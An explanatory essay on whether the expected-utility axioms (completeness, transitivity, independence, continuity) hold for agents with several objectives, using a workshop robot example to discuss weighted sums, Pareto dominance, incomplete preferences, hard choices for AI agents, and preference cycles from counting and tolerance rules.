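# Do the expected-utility axioms hold for an agent with several objectives?

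## The four axioms and what it means to have several objectives

Expected-utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice under risk, where a decision-maker must pick an option without knowing how it will turn out. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much the decision-maker wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. On this theory, a rational decision-maker prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of the idea in 1738. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few conditions on preferences, the axioms of expected utility. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single number.

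Many agents seem to want several things at once. A tenant wants a flat that is large, central and cheap. An engineer wants a robot to finish its task, use little energy and leave everything else roughly as it was. Each of these is an objective, a quantity the agent tries to make as large as possible. It is not obvious that preferences based on three objectives can behave like preferences based on one number.

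### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. Mixing two lotteries p and q means tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α, then running p on heads and q on tails. The mixture, written αp + (1−α)q, is also a lottery. If p gives a prize with probability 0.2 and q gives the same prize with probability 0.6, a half-and-half mixture gives it with probability 0.4.

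Write p ≽ q when the agent regards p as at least as good as q. The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. It is indifferent, p ~ q, when both hold. If neither holds, the two lotteries are incomparable. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the four axioms in this form:

- Completeness: for all p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
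- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Independence: for all p, q, r and every α from 0 up to but not including 1, αp + (1−α)q ≽ αp + (1−α)r if and only if q ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then for some α between 0 and 1, αp + (1−α)r ~ q.

Completeness excludes incomparable lotteries. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, they think that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require it to have one on every question. Most decision theorists still want incomplete preferences to be extendible, meaning that one could fill the gaps without violating Transitivity or any other requirement. Shakerinava and colleagues' definition of p ≻ q as the absence of q ≽ p also relies on Completeness. Without that axiom, the definition would make two incomparable lotteries each strictly better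 than the other.

Many people violate Independence in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The decision-theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. In the first choice, a red ball pays nothing whichever option you take, and you can have either £1000 on green or blue, or £1200 on green alone. In the second, a red ball pays £1000 whichever option you take, and the rest is unchanged. Many people take the £1200 gamble in the first choice and the safe £1000 in the second. But the two choices differ only in what red pays, and within each choice red pays the same under both options, so Independence requires the same preference both times. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money reproduces the popular pattern.

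Continuity excludes outcomes so good or so bad that they outweigh the alternatives at any probability, however small. Suppose an agent ranks b above c and c above a, yet prefers c to every lottery between a and b, even one with a one-in-a-billion chance of a. These preferences violate Continuity because no mixture of a and b is exactly as good as c, but they are not contradictory.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth axiom, Reduction, which says that an agent is indifferent between two lotteries that lead to the same rewards with the same probabilities, regardless of how many chance steps each involves. In the version above, a lottery is a distribution over outcomes, so Reduction holds by definition.

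### From preferences to one number

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Comparing averages of these utilities would be worthless, since other numbers that fit the choices equally well could reverse the comparison. The ordinalists have a point as long as there is no risk. For a finite set of options, a complete and transitive ranking guarantees that a utility function exists, a result found in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, and any other numbers that keep the same order work equally well.

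Lotteries supply the missing information. We can assign utility 0 to some outcome a and utility 1 to some better outcome b; both numbers are arbitrary. If an outcome c lies between them, we find the lottery over a and b that the agent considers exactly as good as c. If that lottery yields b with probability 1/5, then c has utility 1/5. If c is instead better than b, we find the lottery over a and c that the agent considers exactly as good as b. If that lottery gives an even chance of a or c, then c has utility 2.

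Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when this procedure succeeds. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where each sum runs over the outcomes o. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: one may replace u by au + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else will do. Temperature works the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different size, but they agree on whether one rise in temperature is twice another.

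Because the theorem holds in both directions, it gives two tests. Finding one function whose average reproduces an agent's preferences is enough to show that the agent satisfies all four axioms. If no such function exists, at least one axiom fails, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states explicitly, but this test doesn't show which one. Both tests depend only on the agent's preferences, so they apply even if the agent never computes an average.

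### Three plans and three objectives

An agent with several objectives gives each outcome a score vector, which is a list of scores, one per objective. For example, a robot with three plans for tidying a workshop might score each plan on task value, resource saving and low impact. Resource use and impact are scored in reverse, so a higher score is always better.

| Plan | Task value | Resource saving | Low impact |
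|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the room fast and throw out whatever is in the way | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B: return every item to its shelf, slowly | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C: push things to the wall and sweep the floor | 1 | 3 | 2 |

So A = (3,2,1), B = (2,1,3) and C = (1,3,2).

A list of objectives should not count the same consideration more than once. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares two flats by adding up points for location, size and cost. A small central flat gets −2 and a larger one in the suburbs gets 0. If "short commute" and "can get up later" are added as separate advantages of the central flat, with matching drawbacks for the other, the totals become 0 and −2. The flats haven't changed, but location is now counted three times. The robot's designers could make the same mistake with materials it throws away, if the same loss lowered both its score for resource saving and its score for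 low impact.

Pareto dominance compares plans without weighing objectives against each other. A vector v Pareto-dominates a vector v′ when v is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, writes this as vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for all i and vⱼ > v′ⱼ for some j. A plan with vector (3,2,2) would dominate A, but none of the three actual plans dominates another. A is better than B on task value (3 against 2) but worse on low impact (1 against 3). B is better than C on task value (2 against 1) but worse on resource saving (1 against 3). C is better than A on resource saving (3 against 2) but worse on task value (1 against 3).

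The robot needs another way to choose among them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents on several reward signals at once, usually uses scalarisation, a function that turns the score vector into one number. Dominance orders the vectors only partially, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, whereas a scalarised value orders all of them. The field also calls this function a "utility function", so it can be confused with von Neumann and Morgenstern's u, which is recovered from preferences that already satisfy the axioms. A designer picks the scalarisation, and the resulting preferences may or may not satisfy the axioms.

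In the linear case, the overall score is a weighted sum with fixed weights, w₁ times task value plus w₂ times resource saving plus w₃ times low impact. Adding separate scores for each attribute restricts the agent's preferences even if those scores aren't linear. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three attributes and leaving aside a technical condition for very large sets, complete and transitive preferences over lists of attributes have an additive score exactly when they are strongly separable, meaning that the ranking of two lists never depends on the entries they share. For example, suppose someone prefers a 50 m² central flat to a 40 m² beach flat when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. No sum of separate scores for size, location and cost can represent these preferences.

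### Comparing two options and choosing from a menu

The axioms concern two lotteries at a time. Decisions often start from a longer menu, and these require a separate rule that specifies which option or options the agent would take from each menu. The obvious way to base this rule on pairwise comparisons is to select every option that is at least as good as all the others on the menu. Under Completeness and Transitivity, every finite menu contains such an option.

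Not every rule works like that. Suppose a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake but otherwise takes as much as possible. Offered two slices, the guest takes the smaller one, so the choices between pairs form a consistent order. Offered three, the guest takes the middle one, even though the guest would choose the smallest if only those two were available. This is menu dependence, where the choice between two options changes with what else is on offer. It is also possible for the choices between pairs to lack a consistent order while the choices from larger menus have one. For example, a hiring panel might choose between two candidates by majority vote, with results that form a cycle, but choose among three or more by adding up points.

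*Rationality* uses the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for the condition that adding a third option should not reverse the order of the other two. This condition excludes menu dependence. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same name for von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, which concerns mixtures, so the guest's polite choice of cake does not violate it.

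Even with only two options, a single choice doesn't establish what someone prefers. Someone who takes an apple over a banana may prefer the apple, or may be indifferent and have picked at random. If we don't assume Completeness, the two may also be incomparable for that person.

### Fixed weights keep every axiom

Let the robot use the weights 0.5 for task value, 0.3 for resource saving and 0.2 for low impact. Plan A then gets 0.5·3 + 0.3·2 + 0.2·1 = 2.3, plan B gets 1.9 and plan C gets 1.8. For a lottery over plans, the robot averages these numbers:

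U(p) = Σ p(o)·(w₁s₁(o) + w₂s₂(o) + w₃s₃(o)),

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three scores of outcome o. It prefers the lottery with the higher U. This has exactly the form that the theorem asks for, so all four axioms hold, but it is worth checking them one by one.

Completeness and Transitivity hold because U assigns a real number to every lottery, and real numbers are completely and transitively ordered. Independence holds because the U of a mixture is the mixture of the U's. A 70% chance of A combined with a 30% chance of B is worth 0.7·2.3 + 0.3·1.9 = 2.18. With C in place of B, the value is 2.15. The shared term, 0.7·2.3, cancels, leaving 0.3 times the difference between B and C, which has the same sign as the difference itself. Continuity requires a lottery over A and C that is exactly as good as B. Solving 2.3α + 1.8(1−α) = 1.9 gives α = 0.2, so the lottery is a 20% chance of A and an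 80% chance of C. In general, for lotteries p, q and r ordered from best to worst, α = (U(q) − U(r)) / (U(p) − U(r)). If p and r are equally good, any α works.

That 0.2 is also the utility von Neumann's procedure would give to B, on a scale where C has 0 and A has 1. An observer who saw only the robot's choices between lotteries over these plans could infer a single utility function, but not that the robot has three objectives. Engineers use the same fact. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, with a linear weighted sum, one can convert the problem into an equivalent one with a single reward.

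The robot gets the same result here whether it scores each outcome and then averages, or averages the score vectors first. An even chance of A or C has the average vector (2, 2.5, 1.5), which the weights turn into 2.05, and this is also the midpoint of 2.3 and 1.8. Rodriguez-Soto calls this a well-known property of linear functions. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that with curved functions the two orders of calculation can favour different plans. An agent with a curved function still satisfies the axioms if it applies the function to each outcome first and averages afterwards, because the argument above doesn't depend on the score inside the brackets being a sum.

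Having several objectives therefore breaks no axiom by itself; whether the axioms hold depends on the rule that combines the objectives. The result requires the weights to be fixed. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 the robot ranks B first, and with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 it ranks C first. Each set of weights gives an orderly ranking, but a robot that switched between them from one comparison to the next would have no single U, and its preferences could form a cycle.

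It is harder to decide where the weights should come from. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only admissible rule for combining the preferences of a group, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adapts his theorem to reinforcement learning. The theorem does not settle how large the weights should be. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2026) argues that putting objectives on a common numerical scale does not show that the scale measures anyone's preferences. The robot above satisfies all four axioms whether or not its owner would accept losing two points of low impact to gain one point of task value. A designer who cannot defend any particular weights might prefer to rely on dominance alone, which would leave A, B and C unranked.

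## Pareto dominance: transitive but incomplete

An agent that relies on dominance alone weakly prefers v to v′ (v ≽ v′) if and only if vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ for all i. It strictly prefers v when v Pareto-dominates v′, and it is indifferent only when all the scores match.

Two lines prove that this relation is transitive:

- If v ≽ v′ and v′ ≽ v″, then vᵢ ≥ v′ᵢ ≥ v″ᵢ for every i, so v ≽ v″.
- If either comparison is strict on some objective j, then vⱼ > v″ⱼ, so v ≻ v″.

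Strict preferences therefore cannot form a cycle. If A dominated B, B dominated C and C dominated A, then A would dominate itself, so one of A's scores would be higher than itself.

The simplest way to extend dominance to lotteries is to average each objective separately and compare the averages. Transitivity carries over because the proof works for any vectors. Independence also holds, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the gap between them on each objective by the same factor without changing its sign. Completeness still fails, since none of the robot's plans A = (3,2,1), B = (2,1,3) and C = (1,3,2) dominates another.

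Continuity, in the form given above, also fails. The vector (3,3,3) dominates A, and A dominates (1,1,1), so continuity requires some mixture of (3,3,3) and (1,1,1) to be exactly as good as A. But every such mixture has three equal scores and A doesn't, so none of them is exactly as good as A. A weaker condition still holds. If a sequence of lotteries, each at least as good as q, approaches a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as q.

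### Incomparable options are not equal

Suppose the robot's software compares two plans and returns 1 if the first dominates, −1 if the second does, and 0 otherwise. Reading 0 as "equally good" would violate Transitivity. Let A+ = (3,2,2) be a version of A with less impact. B is worse than both A and A+ on task value and better than both on low impact, so it is comparable with neither. The software therefore returns 0 for A against B and for B against A+. If 0 meant "equally good", A would be as good as B and B as good as A+. Transitivity would then imply that A is at least as good as A+, which is false because A+ dominates A.

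The strict preferences still contain no cycle. The problem comes entirely from the label on the undecided pairs, and it disappears if the software can give a fourth answer, "incomparable". The label also matters in practice, because an agent that swaps freely between undecided options could trade A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with less than it had.

Philosophers use the same pattern as a test for incomparability, called the small-improvement test. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) applies it to a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother, and finds neither option better. If the two options were exactly equal, he should prefer joining once it is improved slightly, so that he would contribute a little more to the war. If he still has no preference, the original options were not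 equal.

The test assumes that equality is transitive and that the agent notices the improvement. Someone who can't taste one extra grain of sugar might also have no preference after the change, without any deep conflict of values. Uncertainty can produce the same result, and some philosophers, called epistemicists, hold that hard choices are always hard because we don't know which option is better. Wang disagrees, because he thinks the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. The robot's case is simpler, since the scores are given and the rule for comparing them is explicit. Raising A's low-impact score doesn't change how A compares with B until that score reaches 3, at which point A dominates.

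### A set of utilities instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected-utility theory, called Completeness "very dubious" as an idealisation, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021). The paper credits the mathematician Robert Aumann with the first systematic treatment of the theory without Completeness, in 1962. Aumann thought all the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real people, but he found only Completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

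What replaces the single utility function is a set of them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that, under suitable conditions, an agent whose preferences satisfy the other axioms has a set U of utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o) for every u in U.

The agent prefers p only when no function in U gives q a higher average and at least one gives p a higher average. If two functions disagree about which lottery is better, the lotteries are incomparable. With a single function in U, this is ordinary expected utility. For a finite set of outcomes, the representation requires Transitivity, Independence and the weaker, limit-preserving form of continuity. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, describes such preferences as the rankings on which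 a family of complete preferences unanimously agrees. The family could represent the preferences of a group of people, or the possible future tastes of one person who is unsure what they will be.

The Pareto agent fits this form, with one utility function for each objective. A designer who can narrow down the weights, without settling on exact ones, gets a less hesitant agent by filling U with weighted sums. Here are three possible sets of weights, and the scores they give the plans:

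| Weights (task value, resource saving, low impact) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

If U contains only the first two, the agent prefers A to B and B to C, although no plan dominates another. If U contains all three, A is incomparable with both B and C, but the agent still prefers B to C. Preferences can therefore be more or less incomplete, ranging from those of an agent with one fixed set of weights, which can compare every pair of plans, to those of an agent that relies on dominance alone.

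The set U is unique only up to changes that leave the preferences the same, such as multiplying its functions by positive factors, adding constants to them, or including weighted sums of functions already in the set. For example, adding the sum of the Pareto agent's three objectives with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 doesn't change its preferences, because a lottery that averages at least as high on every objective also averages at least as high on the weighted sum.

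Leonetti shows that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, the theorem holds when the set of outcomes is finite or countably infinite and can fail when it is uncountable. McCarthy and his co-authors show that it also holds in some uncountable cases under an extra condition, which limits how many different orders of magnitude the agent's preferences can have. Leonetti also finds that, without assuming Transitivity or continuity, preferences that satisfy Independence can still be represented by a family of such sets.

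### Schmeidler's theorem

David Schmeidler's 1971 note, *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, seems to rule out incomplete preferences. It shows that preferences must be complete if they are transitive, include at least one strict preference, and satisfy two continuity conditions, and if the space of options is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. The first continuity condition is the one above, that weak preference survives in the limit. The second is that strict preference survives small changes: if x ≻ y, then everything close enough to x is also better than y, and x is better than everything close enough to y.

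The proof uses the fact that in a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. A set is open if it contains everything close enough to each of its members, and closed if it contains the limits of its members.

1. Suppose x ≻ y. Consider all options z with z ≻ y or x ≻ z. This set is open, because strict preference survives small changes. It is also closed, because it doesn't grow if we replace ≻ with ≽: an option equal to y is worse than x, and an option equal to x is better than y. So it is the whole space, and every option is better than y or worse than x.
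2. Suppose z and w are incomparable. By step 1, z is better than y or worse than x. Let it be better than y; the other case is a mirror image. Applying step 1 to the pair z ≻ y, we find that w is better than y or worse than z. It can't be worse than z, so it is better than y.
3. Now consider all options worse than both z and w. The set contains y, and it is open. It is also closed, since an option that is at most as good as both cannot equal either one without making z and w comparable. So this set, too, is the whole space. But then it contains z, and z is worse than itself, which is impossible.

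The theorem applies only if the space of options is connected. If the robot only ever compared A, B and C, the options would be three separate points and the theorem would not apply. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) reports that Khan and Uyanık later proved the converse, that if every preference meeting the other conditions is complete, the space must be connected. Lotteries connect the robot's plans, since one can move from A to B by gradually raising the probability of B. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık, 2018) extends the result to lotteries without assuming Independence, using continuity conditions that concern only the mixing probabilities.

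The Pareto agent escapes because a small change can undo its strict preferences. It prefers A+ to A. A lottery that gives B with probability ε and A+ otherwise has an average of (3−ε, 2−ε, 2+ε), which is below A on task value and resource saving. The lottery is incomparable with A for every positive ε, however small. Galaabaatar and colleagues call such preferences "fragile", and they prove that all incomplete preferences that are transitive and continuous in the weaker sense are fragile somewhere.

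A designer could remove this fragility by making the robot prefer a plan only if it is better on all three objectives, but the other continuity condition then fails. A lottery with a small chance δ of (4,3,2) and A+ otherwise averages (3+δ, 2+δ, 2), which beats A on all three objectives for any positive δ. At δ = 0 the lottery is simply A+, which ties with A on two objectives, so the preference disappears. Galaabaatar and colleagues call this defect "flimsy". They quote Aumann's view that the two continuity conditions are "equally plausible", though he found the one that excludes fragility very compelling. According to *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), Schmeidler's 1969 model of markets with indecisive consumers, which came two years before the theorem, assumed only one of the two continuity conditions, that strict preference persists under small changes.

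Both continuity conditions concern limits, so no finite record of choices could refute either one. Yet together with Transitivity they imply Completeness, which most people seem to violate. It is more reasonable to conclude that the two conditions together assume more than they seem to than to call the Pareto agent irrational. The fragility does cause a practical problem, though. A+ beats A only because the two tie exactly on task value and resource saving, and a robot that estimates its scores from noisy data will rarely find exact ties. A plan that is clearly better on every objective keeps its advantage under small errors.

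### Independence against Negative Dominance

A Pareto agent that averages each objective separately will sometimes trade a sure outcome for a gamble, even though it knows it won't prefer the result to what it gave up. For example, suppose a coin toss yields (10,0) on heads and (0,10) on tails. Its average is (5,5), so the agent prefers the toss to a sure (4,4). But the agent prefers neither (10,0) nor (0,10) to (4,4), because each is worse on one objective.

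*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. Negative Dominance states that if a lottery f is strictly preferred to a lottery g, then some possible outcome of f is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of g. For complete preferences this is hardly controversial, because it reduces to the principle that g is at least as good as f whenever every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f. Lederman motivates the axiom for incomplete preferences on the grounds that someone who chooses a lottery receives only one of its outcomes.

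One might blame the averaging. The average (5,5) is the same for our coin toss as for one that yields (10,10) or (0,0), so it loses the information about which scores occur together. But Lederman shows that the conflict survives a much weaker assumption, namely that the agent averages only when a single objective varies. An agent that is neutral about risk on each objective taken alone satisfies it. The argument, with a sure (4,4) as the standard of comparison, goes like this:

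1. An even chance of (0,4) or (8,4) is exactly as good as (4,4), since only the first score varies. The same goes for an even chance of (4,8) or (4,0).
2. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of these four outcomes a probability of 1/4 is also as good as (4,4).
3. Improve (0,4) to (0,8) and (4,0) to (8,0). By Independence, the new lottery is strictly better than (4,4).
4. Regroup the outcomes. (4,8) and (0,8) share their second score, so an even chance between them is as good as (2,8). (8,4) and (8,0) share their first score, so an even chance between them is as good as (8,2).
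5. By Independence again, an even chance of (2,8) or (8,2) is strictly better than (4,4). But neither outcome beats (4,4), so Negative Dominance fails.

The result doesn't depend on the agent refusing every trade-off. Suppose it accepts p over q whenever 2x + y and x + 2y are both at least as high for p as for q, where x and y are the average scores. The outcome (10,0) gets 20 and 10, while (4,4) gets 12 and 12, so the two are still incomparable, and so are (0,10) and (4,4). The coin toss gets 15 and 15, so the agent prefers it to (4,4). Lederman also extends the proof to agents that are risk-averse on each objective. He has to assume that the agent is undecided about trades in both directions, giving up some x for y and some y for x, but it would be odd if only one of these were hard.

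Lederman gives up Independence. In his theory, an agent may average a lottery only if all its outcomes are comparable. An even chance of (10,10) or (0,0) is then as good as (5,5), but the coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) is not. He proves that this rule is consistent with Negative Dominance and with Stochastic Dominance, the principle that a lottery is better if it gives the same chances of better outcomes. The rule violates Independence in step 2, where each half of the four-outcome lottery is exactly as good as (4,4) but the whole lottery is not. Lederman concedes that this differs from Allais's violations, where people might reasonably want the security of a certain prize, and that it needs its own justification. He also hasn't found a simple utility formula for the theory.

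By contrast, representations by a set of utilities imply Independence, and not all of them violate Negative Dominance. Lederman describes an agent that prefers p to q only if p's average is at least as high as q's under every function that never falls as the scores rise. One such function gives 1 to outcomes with both scores at least 4 and 0 to all others. Its average is higher for the sure (4,4) than for the coin toss, so the agent doesn't prefer the coin toss. This agent satisfies both axioms but is extremely indecisive. Even with one objective, it can't compare a sure 5 with an even chance of 0 or 100.

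One can also keep both axioms by rejecting incompleteness. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, combine Negative Dominance with the principle that a lottery is better overall if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With a few modest further assumptions, the two principles rule out many forms of incompleteness in what is good for people and in what is morally better.

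The conclusion therefore depends on how compelling Negative Dominance is. A stronger version, which compares outcomes one state of the world at a time, looks doubtful. Let B+ = (2,2,3) be an improved version of B. One option yields A+ on heads and B+ on tails, while the other yields B on heads and A on tails. However the coin lands, the two results are incomparable, so on the stronger principle the agent need not prefer the first option. Yet the first option gives an even chance of A+ or B+, while the second gives an even chance of A or B. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the first. Negative Dominance allows this preference because A+ is better than A.

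Repetition weakens the case for Negative Dominance a little further. If the agent takes the toss between (10,0) and (0,10) a hundred times, the total has about a 96% chance of beating (400,400), which requires between 40 and 60 heads. Negative Dominance forbids taking a single toss but not the whole series. Averaging looks sensible for a robot that makes thousands of similar small decisions, though Lederman's objection is stronger for a single large decision.

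### Can an AI agent tell a hard choice from a tie?

Wang, whose revised paper appeared at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argues that current AI agents can't identify incomparability. Agents with several objectives, he writes, either maximise a single combined score or compute the Pareto set, which contains every option that no other option dominates. A single score always satisfies Completeness, so it rules out incomparability. The Pareto set doesn't identify incomparability either, because it can contain two options that the user considers equal, two that the user can't compare, or two where the user clearly prefers one. In Wang's example, a consumer chooses between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Both bundles belong to the Pareto set whether the consumer is indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

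His claim about single scores is correct. If A and B tie on a weighted sum with positive weights, any improvement to A, however small, breaks the tie, so A and B count as equal under the small-improvement test.

The claim about Pareto sets is true of the sets but not of the comparisons that produce them. A robot that stores the score vectors can check that A and B each score higher on some objective. It can also run the small-improvement test and find that A+ dominates A but not B. It can therefore distinguish incomparable plans from equal ones in its own preferences. But it can't work out whether its owner finds A and B incomparable, because dominance contains no information about which trade-offs the owner would accept. Better elicitation of the owner's preferences could narrow this gap in the robot's knowledge.

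Wang doubts that data on people's choices could help, since choices alone do not clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. Repeating the small-improvement test could separate incomparability from equality. Someone who finds A and B equal should choose A+, a slightly improved A, over B every time, while someone who can't compare them may keep picking either. The test would still not distinguish incomparability from uncertainty or from a failure to notice the improvement.

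Wang's own proposal also shows that optimisation does not inherently have this limitation. He imagines an agent with several reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it, and if they score different options highest, the choice is hard. This is the expected multi-utility representation with a finite set U. With the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 from the table, the first model scores A higher and the second scores B higher. This is still true if A's low-impact score rises from 1 to 1.5, which gives A 2.4 and 1.95, against 1.9 and 2.2 for B. If it rises to 2.5, A gets 2.6 and 2.45, so both models score A higher and the agent prefers it.

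The proposal has limits that Wang doesn't discuss. With two objectives and two different sets of weights, both models can rate two options equally only if the options have the same score on each objective. So an agent built this way couldn't represent a consumer who is truly indifferent between the two fruit bundles but finds other trades hard. The designer also has to decide which weights to admit, and that decision determines which choices count as hard.

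An agent that finds a choice hard still has to act. Wang lists three options: hand the decision to a human, pick at random, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. A self-driving car can't hand over every hard choice in traffic. Wang doubts that current systems can revise their objectives as people do, or that we should want them to.

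## How rules for combining objectives produce cycles

When dominance does not rank two plans, a robot can still compare them if its designer gives it a rule that covers every pair. Adding the scores with fixed weights is one such rule, but a designer who cannot defend any particular weights will look for rules that seem not to need them. Three common ones compare plans two at a time, objective by objective. The robot can count the objectives on which each plan is ahead, ignore small differences on the most important objective, or rescale the scores before adding them. Each rule satisfies Completeness and looks sensible on any single pair, but each can produce a cycle.

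### Counting objectives

The simplest rule prefers whichever plan scores higher on more objectives. It gives these results for the workshop plans A = (3,2,1), B = (2,1,3) and C = (1,3,2):

| Pair | Task value | Resource saving | Low impact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 > 2 | 2 > 1 | 1 < 3 | A, two to one |
| B against C | 2 > 1 | 1 < 3 | 3 > 2 | B, two to one |
| C against A | 1 < 3 | 3 > 2 | 2 > 1 | C, two to one |

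The robot prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although the scores on each objective form a transitive order. A different pair of objectives makes up the majority in each comparison. A scores higher than B on task value and resource saving, B scores higher than C on task value and low impact, and C scores higher than A on resource saving and low impact.

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century. It can also appear when one person compares options on several criteria. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives an example with three universities ranked on research, teaching and external impact.

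The mathematician Kenneth May tested the pattern on 62 college students, who compared three imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off, another was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the last was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, report that 17 of the students chose in a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles about as often, a quarter of the time, but those cycles would be split about equally between the two directions. All 17 students cycled in the direction that counting predicts. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations utility theory doesn't describe people's preferences even approximately. The experiment is weak support for that claim, since 45 of the 62 students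 ranked the partners consistently.

Requiring a larger majority means that a cycle needs more plans, but it doesn't rule cycles out. Suppose the robot prefers one plan to another only if it is ahead on at least eleven of twelve objectives. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that this rule can still produce a cycle, but only with twelve or more options. In a cycle of m plans, the score on any one objective can rise on at most m − 1 of the m steps, because it must return to where it started. If every step requires a rise on at least k of n objectives, then mk can be at most n(m − 1), so k/n can be at most (m − 1)/m. For eleven out of twelve, m must therefore be at least 12. Only unanimity rules out cycles for any number of plans, and requiring unanimity returns the robot to dominance.

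The result of counting also depends on how the designer groups the objectives. Nurmi adapts Ostrogorski's paradox, a voting puzzle, to a person comparing two political candidates, X and Y, on three policy issues, using five criteria for each issue. On three of the criteria, X is ahead on two issues out of three. On the other two, Y is ahead on all three issues. Counting issues within each criterion, and then counting criteria, favours X by three to two. But Y is ahead on three of the five criteria for every issue, so counting in the opposite order favours Y. Nurmi concludes that the person has no preference between the candidates. A robot that always counted in the same order would have a preference, but that preference would depend on its designer's arbitrary choice of order.

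### Ignoring small differences

Counting treats all objectives as equally important. A designer who cares most about impact might let impact decide, except when the difference is too small to matter or to measure reliably. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this tolerance rule under the name "lexicographic semiorder". His *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer therefore hires the brighter of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise hires the more experienced one.

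Suppose a robot has three plans, each scored on impact and cost, where lower is better. P is (3,10), Q is (4,8) and R is (5,6). The tolerance for impact is 1.

1. P and Q differ by 1 in impact, which is within the tolerance. Cost decides, so the robot prefers Q.
2. Q and R also differ by 1 in impact. Cost decides again, so the robot prefers R.
3. P and R differ by 2 in impact, which exceeds the tolerance. Impact decides, so the robot prefers P.

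The robot prefers R to Q, Q to P and P to R.

The cycle arises because ties within a tolerance are not transitive. An order with a fixed tolerance on one quantity is a semiorder. *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) represents a semiorder with a single function u and a margin of 1, in which x is at most as good as y whenever u(x) ≤ u(y) + 1. On impact alone, strict preference is still transitive, but an impact of 3 ties with 4, and 4 ties with 5, while 3 is better than 5. When cost breaks the two ties, 4 is preferred to 3 and 5 is preferred to 4, which completes the cycle.

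A weighted sum can't produce this cycle. Moving from P to Q saves 2 units of cost but adds 1 unit of impact, and so does moving from Q to R, so moving from P to R is the same trade at double the size. If the robot treats a unit of impact as less bad than 2 units of cost, it accepts all three trades and ranks R first. If it treats a unit of impact as worse than that, it rejects all three and ranks P first. The tolerance rule produces a cycle because it accepts each of the small trades but rejects the double one.

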